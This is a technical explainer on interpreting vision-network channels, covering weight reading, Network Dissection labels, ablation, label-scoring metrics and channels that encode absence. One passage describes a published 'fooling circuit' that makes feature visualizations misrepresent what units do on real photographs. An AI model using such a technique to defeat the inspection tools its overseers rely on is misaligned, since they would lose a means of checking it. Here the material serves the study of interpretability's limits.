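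The weights also give evidence about whether the channel has a second function. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one, but they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. Small weights can add up. In the example, 100 inputs with a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 3 would give 30, as much as a perfect curve. This is a real concern in this layer because Gorton later found curve features there spread over several channels, and such features could reach the next layer through many small weights.

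Once one curve detector is understood, the rest of the family is easy to check, because the pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation. The outgoing weights also fit this reading, since they lead to channels for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, which use the curve detectors as one would expect. An activation map of a curve channel doesn't show how later channels use it.

Other networks have similar channels. Olah and colleagues show curve detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network alongside those from InceptionV1, but call their evidence for such similarities anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that three vision transformers also combine lines at different angles into curve detectors.

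### A curve detector written by hand

If the reading of the weights is right, it should be possible to write a curve detector from it without training a network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues did this by setting every weight by hand from their understanding of the algorithm. Olah describes the resulting network as having hundreds of channels over five layers, with a small Python program to fill in the weights. The team then showed the handmade and trained networks drawn curves of many radii and orientations, and the handmade channels' responses approximated those of the trained ones.

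That comparison uses only activations. The researchers inferred the algorithm from the weights, but they could confirm that it does what they thought only by running pictures through both networks. The check covers only the pictures they ran. Drawn curves are the easiest case, and the hand-made channels did not handle varied colours and textures as the originals do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the algorithm is enough to detect a drawn curve, but much weaker evidence that InceptionV1 does nothing else. A network with extra machinery for textures, or for some rare second function, could have responded similarly to the same drawings.

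Editing the original network is a more direct test, though it also needs images. Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit (a set of features and the weights between them) should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights. Their example is a circuit for dogs' heads, in which one pathway detects heads that face left and a mirrored one detects heads that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later channels respond to either. When the researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right, according to Olah. The slides give no error rates, so it is hard to tell how far the errors were confined to those animals.

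### Influences that cancel in the weights

Expanded weights can suggest that one channel has no effect on another when it has a strong one. Voss and colleagues give the example of boundary detectors such as 3b:345, which respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction by combining high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways. Fine texture on the left excites one of these detectors and inhibits the other.

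Let l be the activation of a fine-texture channel on the left of a possible boundary, and r the activation of the same channel on the right. With invented weights, the two high-low frequency detectors are

$$A=\max(0,\;2l-2r),\qquad B=\max(0,\;2r-2l)$$

and the boundary detector's pre-activation is A + B. The expanded weight from the left position is the sum over the two paths, 2·1 + (−2)·1 = 0. It is also 0 from the right position. Anyone who read only the expanded weights would conclude that fine texture has nothing to do with this boundary detector.

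| Where the fine texture is | l | r | A | B | Boundary detector | Predicted from expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Right only | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both sides | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the right side is blank, raising l from 0 to 3 raises the boundary detector from 0 to 6. When the right side already has fine texture, the same change lowers it from 6 to 0. The influence is large in both cases, but its sign depends on the rest of the image. ReLU causes this dependence. Without it, B would always equal −A, so the two would sum to zero and the expanded weights would be right.

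In InceptionV1, the fine-texture channel could be number 89 in layer conv2d2. It strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed 3b:345, but that influence cancels out in the expanded weights. The individual weights are still correct, and a reader who examines one layer at a time will find the 2 and the −2.

Voss and colleagues suggest computing the gradient on a particular example, a calculation that takes into account which ReLUs are open. In the table, the gradient for l is 2 in the first row and −2 in the second. They also suggest collecting gradients over many examples and sorting them into typical cases, or finding the largest possible gradient. Only this last method could work without images.

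### When the labels are wrong

Weight diagrams rely heavily on feature visualizations for their labels. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that these images can be unrelated to how a unit behaves on photographs. They added a small "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1 that works because synthetic images look nothing like photographs, even to a simple classifier. Their classifier told the two apart with 99.49% accuracy. In simplified form, the output of the manipulated unit A is

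$$A=\max(0,\;D-k\,n)+\max(0,\;F-k\,(1-n))$$

where n is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and k is a very large number. F is the unit's original response, and D can be anything the manipulator likes. With k = 1,000, F = 7 and D = 40, a photograph gives 0 + 7 = 7, the original response. A synthetic image with the same values gives 40 + 0 = 40. Feature visualization therefore climbs towards whatever excites D, which could be the *Mona Lisa*.

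In one version, every unit in the last layer ended up with the visualization of the unit 100 places away. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Geirhos and colleagues also fooled the method in a different network, ResNet-50, without using a classifier. They added a path that stays at zero unless the response is stronger than any a photograph produces, as responses to synthetic images usually are. All 512 channels in one layer then had nearly the same visualization, and accuracy did not change.

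Geirhos and colleagues also tested the unmodified InceptionV1, since most weight diagrams come from networks that nobody has tampered with. For each class in the last layer, they compared the activations its synthetic image caused throughout the network with those caused by real photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for the synthetic "crocodile" image were about as different from those for crocodile photographs as the activations for photographs of flowers or pizza were. Similarity rose only in the last third, so a synthetic image can lead to the right classification through different processing than a photograph does.

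ResNet-50 has 156 silent channels, 0.69% of its total, which output zero for every image in ImageNet's training set. Their feature visualizations look as meaningful as those of other channels. A weight diagram could therefore include a silent channel with a convincing visualization and large weights, even though the channel never activated on more than a million photographs.

A wrong label can make a reader misinterpret a correct weight. A positive weight between images of a curve and a circle suggests that curves help the network find circles. But if the first channel responds mainly to fur in photographs, the weight means that fur excites the second channel, whatever the second channel detects. Longer paths are also more likely to include a wrong label. If each label independently had a 90% chance of being right, both labels on a connection would be right 81% of the time, and all five labels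 on a path through five layers would be right 59% of the time.

The curve channels' labels are better supported than most. They also rest on hand-labelled photographs and drawn curves. Geirhos and colleagues found no silent channels in InceptionV1, and the images in their comparison of routes were made for the last layer rather than for 3b. There is less evidence for labels deeper in the network. In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of 10,000 channels quite well, with around 80% coverage in the early layers.

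Geirhos and colleagues stress that they don't consider feature visualization a dead end. They prove that it can't predict a network's behaviour without assumptions about the network, but a person who reads the weights already knows something about it. For example, someone who traced the inputs of the manipulated unit A would find two gates and a classifier, which should make them suspicious.

They also borrow a lesson from neuroscience about outgoing connections. Lehky and Sejnowski studied model neurons that looked like edge detectors from their inputs, but their outgoing connections showed that they helped determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave. Feature visualization ignores outgoing connections, while a diagram of the weights on both sides of a channel at least includes them.

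### What a weight, an activation and a contribution each establish

In the curve example, the matching early channel had an activation of 3 at a position where its weight was 2, so it contributed 6 to the channel in 3b. The activation, the weight and the contribution measure different things.

| | Weight: 2 | Activation: 3 | Contribution: 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the picture? | No | Yes | Yes |
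| What it gives | How much each unit of activation would add to the next pre-activation, on any picture | How strongly the early channel responded at this position in this picture | How much that response added to the next pre-activation in this picture |
| What it leaves open | Whether the early channel is ever active there | What caused the response, and whether later layers use it | What happens on other pictures, and beyond the next layer |

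Weights therefore describe possible influences over all inputs. That description is exact for two adjacent layers but approximate when weights are multiplied through a ReLU, as with the boundary detector. Even an exact weight of 2 has no effect in a photograph where the early channel is zero.

An activation shows only how the network responds to one image. *Activation Atlas*, an article about displaying the activations from many images together, calls this a major weakness of visualizing activations. Looking at more images helps, but it doesn't show whether the network uses what its activations contain. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that activations can contain structure that comes from the data and plays no part in the model's computation. For instance, a channel's map may closely match where faces appear because the channel responds to skin colours, while every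 later layer uses it only to recognize sand.

Contributions show which possible influences operated in a given picture. They settled the question about clocks for 3b:379, which neither the map nor the weights could have done alone. However, a large contribution to a unit may have no effect beyond that unit. If one channel contributes 6 and another −10, the pre-activation is −4 and ReLU outputs 0. Contributions also don't show what the unit would do in another picture, and the weights are better for predicting that.

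### Large weights in language models

Researchers have recently tested how much they can learn from weights alone in language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The results may not carry over to convolutional networks, but the calculation is closely related. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders, which imitate a layer of the model with many features that are rarely active. The influence of one feature on another is then an activation that depends on the text, multiplied by a number that is the same for every text.

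Golimblevskaia and colleagues' method, WeightLens, uses a model's weights to propose which tokens activate a feature. It keeps only connections that are far larger than the rest, because meaningful weights are hard to tell from noise. Then it runs each proposed token through the model and discards those that fail to activate the feature. As with the hand-made curve detector, the proposal comes from weights and the check from activations. For features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, the descriptions were at least as good as those from existing methods. WeightLens can't describe features that depend on context, so the researchers use a second method for these, which starts from activations.

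Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested whether large weights matter. They trained a single-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, then multiplied out its weights into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, features and outputs, which resemble expanded weights. For the token "IN", the largest connection to an output favours "utions" as the next token. In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights, and attribute them to the model packing more connections into its narrow internal channel than fit without overlap.

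They scored each connection by how much it changes the model's output and by whether removing it makes the predictions better or worse. A connection's size did not reliably predict either, and helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest connections were sensible and useful. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest connections pointed to Arabic script.

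Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the model's error measure by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3 at the end of training. Most connections in the large table therefore have little effect. But almost half of the connections in a random sample helped on average, if only slightly, so tens of millions would remain to be read in a model with one layer. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would shorten the list more than a better way of scoring connections. They add that interference was the original reason researchers began tracing influences on one prompt at a time, where a connection counts only if its source is active.

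## Network Dissection: comparing maps with labelled image regions

To read a diagram of weights, you have to know what each channel responds to, and finding that out by hand is slow. Cammarata and colleagues spent months on ten channels, and a single layer can have hundreds. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the labelling. It compared each channel's maps with images whose regions were already labelled, and gave the channel the label that best matched its bright areas.

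### From a map to a score

The pictures come from Broden, which merges several labelled datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several, so a pixel on a black cat's leg may be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to the whole picture.

1. Run every picture through the network and collect the channel's activations at all positions.
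2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture by bilinear interpolation. Each value goes at the centre of its unit's receptive field, which avoids the shift that simple stretching causes.
4. Turn the enlarged map into a mask, with 1 wherever the value reaches the threshold and 0 elsewhere.
5. Compare the mask with the labelled region of every concept and keep the best match.

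The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU). If M_k(x) is the mask of channel k on picture x, and L_c(x) is the region labelled with concept c, then

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose the channel's mask has 40 cells, the concept's region has 50, and they share 10. Together they cover 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 cells, so the IoU is 10/80 = 0.125. A quarter of the channel's mask lies on the concept, and the mask covers a fifth of the concept's region. The IoU drops both when the mask includes cells outside the concept's region and when it misses cells inside it, so the score alone doesn't show which error lowered it.

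Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector if its best IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two masks of 40 cells each exceed it by sharing only four cells (4/76 = 0.053). Their project page shows ten channels of ResNet-152 as examples for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, with IoUs between 0.087 and 0.293. Even at 0.293, two masks of equal size share less than half of their cells.

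The score also depends on how much space a concept takes up. The channel's mask covers about 0.5% of all positions by construction. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a mask entirely inside it scores only 0.5/5 = 0.1, and a concept that covers more than 12.5% can't reach 0.04. The exact shares vary because the sums include only pictures with some label of the same category. A low score may therefore mean that the concept covers a large area, not that the channel matches it poorly.

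### Labels by layer and by network

Bau and colleagues checked their labels with human raters, using an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. Each rater saw 15 pictures with a channel's most active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people in the 2014 study of scene networks. In an extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) sorted the channels by type of concept.

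| Layer | Channels that people could describe | Colours and textures | Parts, objects and scenes | Raters accepted the human description | Raters accepted the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 26 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 137 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 158 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 151 | 91% | 71% |

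The few remaining channels respond to materials. The percentages refer only to channels that people could describe, so they leave out the hardest cases. Some disagreements come from Broden's fixed vocabulary. The procedure labelled one fourth-layer channel "chequered" where people had written "windows", and another "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". If Broden has no word for what a channel responds to, the channel gets the nearest available word or no label.

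To compare networks, Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts had a detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognizing a scene involves many objects. However, the count tends to be higher in layers with more channels. Zhou and colleagues found that VGG-16 had the most detectors relative to its number of channels. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels also produced many more detectors with almost the same accuracy, but widening it further added few new concepts.

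One result suggests that the labels reflect what a network detects. A network trained to colour in grey photographs never receives colours as input and, as one would expect, had almost no colour detectors.

Another result makes the labels look less definite. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes. In the fifth layer, 139 of 256 channels kept their labels. One of the other 117 changed from white dogs to waterfalls. Among those 117, the old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31 and similar colours in 18. Perhaps some of these channels always responded to a certain look, and a label such as "dog" only named the most common thing in pictures with that look.

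### Mixing the channels

An earlier study had found no difference in interpretability between single channels and random combinations of channels. If that were right, any weighted sum of maps would be as easy to label as a single channel's map.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, which replaces each channel with a weighted mixture of all of them. Suppose channel A responds to dogs and channel B to lamps. A rotation by 45° gives two new channels, roughly 0.7A + 0.7B and 0.7B − 0.7A. A dog that produces A = 10 and B = 0 now produces 7 and −7, while a lamp that produces A = 0 and B = 10 now produces 7 and 7. The first new channel has the same value for both, but the two channels together still distinguish dogs from lamps, because rotating back recovers A and B.

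After a full random rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. The rotation loses no information, since a later layer can undo it exactly. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above a rotated layer from scratch, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without the rotation. A network can therefore classify about as well with channels that are much harder to label.

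This is good evidence that channels match human concepts better than random mixtures do. It doesn't show that they do better than every mixture, and Gorton later used autoencoders to find curve features in mixtures chosen for the purpose. The rotated channels also show again that strongest examples can mislead. Some mixtures seemed to detect heads consistently in their top pictures, but had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single channel.

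### Labels with AND, OR and NOT

Network Dissection gives each channel one word, which can't describe a channel that responds to both dogs and horses. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used logical formulas instead. They found the formulas with a beam search, which starts from the best single concepts, extends each with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats.

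Suppose the 50-cell concept from the earlier example is "dog". Another 20 cells show horses, and the 40-cell mask covers 12 of them. "Dog OR horse" then has 70 cells and shares 22 with the mask, so its IoU is 22/88 = 0.25. If 30 of these 70 cells are in indoor pictures and the mask covers only 2 of those 30, "(Dog OR horse) AND NOT indoors" has 40 cells and shares 20 with the mask, so its IoU is 20/60 = 0.33.

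Mu and Andreas applied the search to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. With single concepts, the average IoU was 0.059, and 15 channels had the label "pool table". With formulas of up to ten concepts, the average rose to 0.099. One channel was labelled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, but it responded to sports grounds in general, except football fields, and the longer formula scored 0.17. A longer formula can fit better just because it has more parts to adjust, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation.

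They also inspected 128 channels by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. These percentages depend on whether the inspector notices what the concepts in a formula have in common. For example, they interpreted "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. An inspector who missed that connection would have counted the channel as polysemantic.

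*What is Missing?* points out that the "NOT blue" in a label such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" shows only that the channel's mask seldom overlaps blue regions. It doesn't show that blue inhibits the channel. In the invented example, indoor animals might just be smaller or darker. Finding out whether a concept suppresses a channel requires adding the concept to pictures and checking whether the channel's activation falls.

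Mu and Andreas used their formulas to choose edits to pictures that would change the network's answers. The channel for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole", and when they made the water in a picture blue, the answer changed to "grotto". It also changed in several other networks, which suggests that the cause lies more in the training pictures than in this channel. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room", as they expected from another channel's formula, but this did not hold across the other networks. These are selected examples, and changing a picture affects many channels at once. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as proof of a cause.

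*CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for written descriptions of channels, notes that the method is limited in practice by its need for pictures with labelled regions. The search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) reports that 33% of the formulas beam search found for one range of activations in a DenseNet were not the best available.

### Below the top half per cent

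These labels describe only a channel's strongest responses, but later layers receive the weaker ones too. In a 13×13 map, the strongest 0.5% of cells averages less than one cell per picture.

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each channel's nonzero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula of three concepts for each range. The results below are for the last layer of ResNet-18.

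| Range of activations | Average IoU | Share of the mask that lies on the labelled region | Channels with only a default label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

La Rosa and colleagues found that the search gives default labels, such as "black OR blue OR grey", even to untrained networks. These labels therefore indicate that the activations don't track any concept in the dataset. Default labels are most common in the weakest activation range, yet this range has the highest IoU, because large regions overlap by chance. If a mask and a label each cover a random half of the picture, they share a quarter of it and together cover three quarters, which gives an IoU of 0.33. Comparing IoU between ranges, or between rare and common concepts, can therefore be misleading.

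The third column matters most to someone reading a map. On average, most of the bright area in a channel's map lacks the property the channel is named after. Even in the strongest range, only 22% of a channel's mask lies on regions that fit its formula. With Network Dissection's own threshold and single-word labels, the figure is 14%. Enlarging a coarse map causes part of this mismatch.

In the middle and upper ranges, La Rosa and colleagues often saw labels become more specific as activations rose. For example, one channel responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Weaker activations also tended to surround the object that the strongest ones marked, so a dim ring around a bright spot may be a response to the object's surroundings. Other channels had unrelated labels in different ranges, such as one with windmills, closets and amusement parks. Judging by hand, La Rosa and colleagues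 counted about 85% of 128 channels as polysemantic over the full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found for the highest activations. Five formulas give more chances of a mismatch than one, and they acknowledge that the judgement is subjective, but a label from the top half per cent of activations is still a poor guide to the rest of the map.

### Removing channels from a classifier

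A label can fit a channel that the network hardly uses. Mu and Andreas found that their network was somewhat more accurate on pictures that activated channels whose labels fit well (a correlation of 0.31), but this doesn't show that those channels produced the correct answers. A more direct test is ablation, which means setting a channel to zero and running the network again.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this with a VGG-16 that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 channels of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one harmed the recognition of ski resorts in the training pictures. Then they removed the most important ones and tested the network on other pictures. With four channels removed, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With 20 removed,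 it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing those 20 barely changed accuracy over all 365 classes, which went from 53.3% to 52.6%. Removing the other 492 instead reduced it to 2.1%, so channels that matter little for ski resorts are essential for other scenes.

The experiment shows that a few channels matter a great deal for one class. It did not use *Network Dissection* labels to choose which channels to remove, so it doesn't directly test whether each label is right.

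*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) seems to give the opposite result. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each channel was for one class, using the same kind of index that Gale and colleagues later criticized as CCMAS. They then removed channels and measured the effect on overall performance. Selective channels were no more important than others. In a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they were less important, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and importance. Most of the correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

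The two studies measured different effects. One class out of 365 contributes at most 0.27 percentage points to overall accuracy, so a channel could be indispensable for recognising ski resorts even if removing it barely changed overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found both effects. Removing one unit hardly changed overall accuracy but significantly reduced accuracy on a subset of classes.

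The two studies also measured different properties. A channel that responds to snow could help the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos. It would have low selectivity for any one class, but "snow" would still be an accurate label. Morcos and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against judging a channel's importance by its class selectivity, but we can conclude little from it about channels with labels such as "snow".

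Removing one channel at a time can also understate a channel's importance, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) discusses. If either of two similar channels is enough to recognize snow, removing one changes nothing, and both look unimportant. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments that removed many units together and suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial after all. Ablation also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective channels, because the rest of the network learned to work with them. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by adding a term to the training objective that raises or lowers selectivity. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), class selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the data, which a test on the finished network would miss.

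### Sanity checks for the scores

Researchers have judged channel labels in many ways besides IoU, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 of them. These measures can disagree. For example, in a set of six pictures, a channel might respond to two dogs and a cat but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The right label is "pet", but "animal" also gets a perfect score if we measure only the fraction of pictures exciting the channel that fit the label, as does "dog" if we measure only the fraction of pictures fitting the label that excite the channel. IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

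They turned this into two tests. The first deletes a random half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests. The table includes some of their results, averaged over several vision and language networks. Each percentage is the share of channels or other units whose score fell by more than 0.001.

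| Score | What it measures | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the most exciting inputs that have the concept | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of inputs with the concept that excite the channel | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which label and channel agree | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Mean activation difference | Average response with the concept minus average response without it | 59.8% | 99.3% |
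| IoU | Overlap divided by union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | How closely activations and labels vary together | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The label serves as a prediction of the channel here, so "recall" is what Gale and colleagues call precision. Oikarinen and colleagues required more than 90% in both tests and in simulations with ideal channels. Only correlation, IoU, the closely related F1-score, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under a precision-recall curve) passed.

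Most of the other measures fail because concepts are rare. Suppose a channel responds to exactly the 5 pictures out of 10,000 that show a zebra. If we wrongly label 5 more pictures "zebra", IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.95% because the other 9,990 pictures still count as agreement.

Recall fails for a different reason. It ignores pictures that don't activate the channel, which is how AlexNet's unit 1199 could be mistaken for a Monarch detector. The human ratings in *Network Dissection* have the same flaw because raters saw only the most active patches, so the paper's IoU scores are better evidence than the ratings meant to validate them.

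Passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient. Oikarinen and colleagues also took units whose correct label they knew, such as those in a classifier's output layer, and checked whether each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. They think IoU does worse than correlation because thresholding discards information and no single threshold suits every channel.

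### Names written by a language model

Newer systems can name channels without a dataset of labelled regions. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images. The system first picks the five channels of a VGG-16 that contributed most to a particular answer. For each channel, it gives GPT-4o example pictures with the relevant areas highlighted and prompts it to describe the pattern they share. Further prompts are used to relate this pattern to the original photograph and combine the answers into a summary.

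For a photograph of a lizard, the names included "lizards", "elongated green leaves or stems" and "circular holes or openings". The last name came from pictures of cassette reels and birdhouses, and the language model connected it to the lizard's eye. The summary gives each channel a percentage of influence, from 40.62% for "lizards" to 8.14% for the holes. The percentages add up to 100%, so they are shares among the five chosen channels, not the whole layer.

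A system that uses free wording isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary, so it could write "vertical rails" where Mu and Andreas's formulas could not. But the names still come from a few selected pictures per channel, which can't show whether a name is too broad. Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the quality and helpfulness of explanations for eight photographs, but people can find an explanation helpful even if the name wouldn't predict the channel's response to a new picture.

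The explanations can also make a doubtful name sound convincing. For a photograph of a cheeseburger, one important channel had the name "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", and its map highlighted the French fries. The language model's explanation was that fries have a similar shape and often come with cheeseburgers. The name may be right, but the channel could equally respond to parallel edges of any kind. Scoring both names by correlation on a large set of ordinary pictures would help decide between them.

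## Channels that respond when something is missing

A label such as "dog" or "crosswalk" describes what makes a channel's map bright. Readers also take a dark map as a sign that the labeled thing isn't in the picture. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* teaches this reading. In its cat-and-dog network, more and more maps are blank in the deeper layers, which according to the book means that "the pattern encoded by the filter isn't found in the input image".

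A blank activation map often means that the channel's feature is absent from the image, since most features are rare. But a map can also be blank when the feature is clearly visible. Similarly, a map may be bright partly because something is missing from the image.

### What a blank map can mean

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) ask how a channel that detects bananas could avoid responding to the bills of ducks. One way is to have a negative weight on an input that detects something ducks have and bananas lack. Suppose the channel has a weight of 1 on an input a from curved yellow shapes, a weight of −2 on an input b from feathers, and a bias of −1.

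| Picture | Yellow curve (a) | Feathers (b) | Pre-activation | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A bare wall | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A banana in deep shadow | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A duck with a yellow bill | 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| A banana lying on feathers | 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| A grey pigeon | 0 | 2 | −5 | 0 |

The negative weight suppresses the channel on the duck, as intended, but also on the banana on feathers. The banana in shadow is too faint to overcome the bias. If the channel were dead, with a bias of −100, for instance, even the first banana would give 0, so it helps to check that the channel responds to some other picture before interpreting a blank map.

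The pre-activation separates only some of these cases. A banana with a few feathers (a = 3, b = 1.5) gives 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, the same as the wall. The contributions distinguish these two, because the banana adds 3 and the feathers subtract 3, while both contributions are zero for the wall.

### Curves that excite and inhibit at once

Hamblin and colleagues made this separation for 3b:379, the curve detector in InceptionV1. They multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the gradient of the channel's pre-activation, then added up the positive products and the negative products separately:

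$$E^{+}=\sum_i \max(0,\,S_i),\qquad E^{-}=\sum_i \max(0,\,-S_i),\qquad S_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}$$

Here h_i is an activation in the previous layer and f is the channel's pre-activation. For the duck in the table, E⁺ is 3 and E⁻ is 4.

Hamblin and colleagues computed both totals for the central cell of the channel's map on ImageNet's validation photographs. Both totals were close to zero for plain patches of colour. Curves facing the wrong way had a large negative total. A third group, which they call maximally tense images, had large positive and negative totals. Some of these images contain a curve in the preferred orientation and an opposing curve elsewhere in the receptive field. When the two totals balance, the cell is dark even though the image contains the kind of curve the channel detects. In other tense images, the exciting and inhibiting inputs come from the same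 spot, and these images are harder to interpret.

Tense images can also mislead, because large contributions on both sides don't prove that the feature was present and suppressed. In the earlier example of superposition, four channels stored six features, and a unit detected cars by adding channels A and B and subtracting C and D. A dog activates A and C, so it contributes 1 and −1 to the car unit. The negative weight only cancels the overlap between the codes for dogs and cars, but the result looks like a little evidence for a car being suppressed, even though the picture contains no car. Hamblin and colleagues raise this problem themselves.

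### The definition of encoded absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues studied what the same negative weights do to bright maps. In *What is Missing?* they define a channel as encoding the absence of a concept, in the context of a picture x, if adding the concept lowers the channel's activation:

$$f_j\big([x,\;C=1]\big) \;<\; f_j\big([x,\;C=0]\big)$$

where f_j is the activation of channel j, and C is 1 if the picture contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't.

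A network can produce this with a negative weight from the concept and some source of positive input that keeps the channel active when the concept is missing. The simplest version is

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-2b)$$

| a | b | z |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a = 3, the channel outputs 3 if b is missing and 1 if b is present. Someone who sees the 3 can find a in the picture, but can't find b because it isn't there. If a is missing, z is 0 with or without b. The definition therefore refers to a particular picture, since the channel doesn't always detect a missing b.

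The positive input can also come from an average over the previous layer or from the bias. A channel that computes ReLU(3 − 2b) is bright on a blank wall, like the edge detector with a bias of +3 in the first section.

Some networks don't need a negative weight for a channel to respond more strongly when something is missing. If a layer divides each channel by the average size of all its channels, a strong response in one channel weakens the others. The normalization layer in ConvNeXt V2 multiplied three maps of sizes 6, 2 and 1 by 2, two thirds and one third. If the feature behind the strongest map disappeared and that map's size fell from 6 to 1, the average would drop from 3 to 1.33, and the layer would multiply the second map by 1.5 instead of two thirds.

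The definition is very broad, because any decrease counts and a "concept" can be any family of patterns that affect the channel in the same way, whether or not a person would group them together. By this standard, 3b:379 encodes the absence of opposing curves, although most people would call it a curve detector. Almost any channel with negative weights will encode the absence of something. It is more informative to ask how strongly the concept affects the channel and whether the network's answers depend on it.

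### A motion detector and a green pixel

Hesse and colleagues began by setting a network's weights by hand, based on a model of motion vision in the fruit fly. Some of the fly's neurons respond to rightward motion and are inhibited by leftward motion. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so the inhibition helps the fly distinguish it from something moving past.

The network takes two consecutive video frames. Its first layer has one channel for rightward motion and one for leftward motion. The first output is the rightward channel minus the leftward channel, and the second is their average. If each channel is 1 when there is motion in its direction and 0 otherwise, an object moving right gives outputs of 1 and 0.5, while motion in both directions gives 0 and 1.

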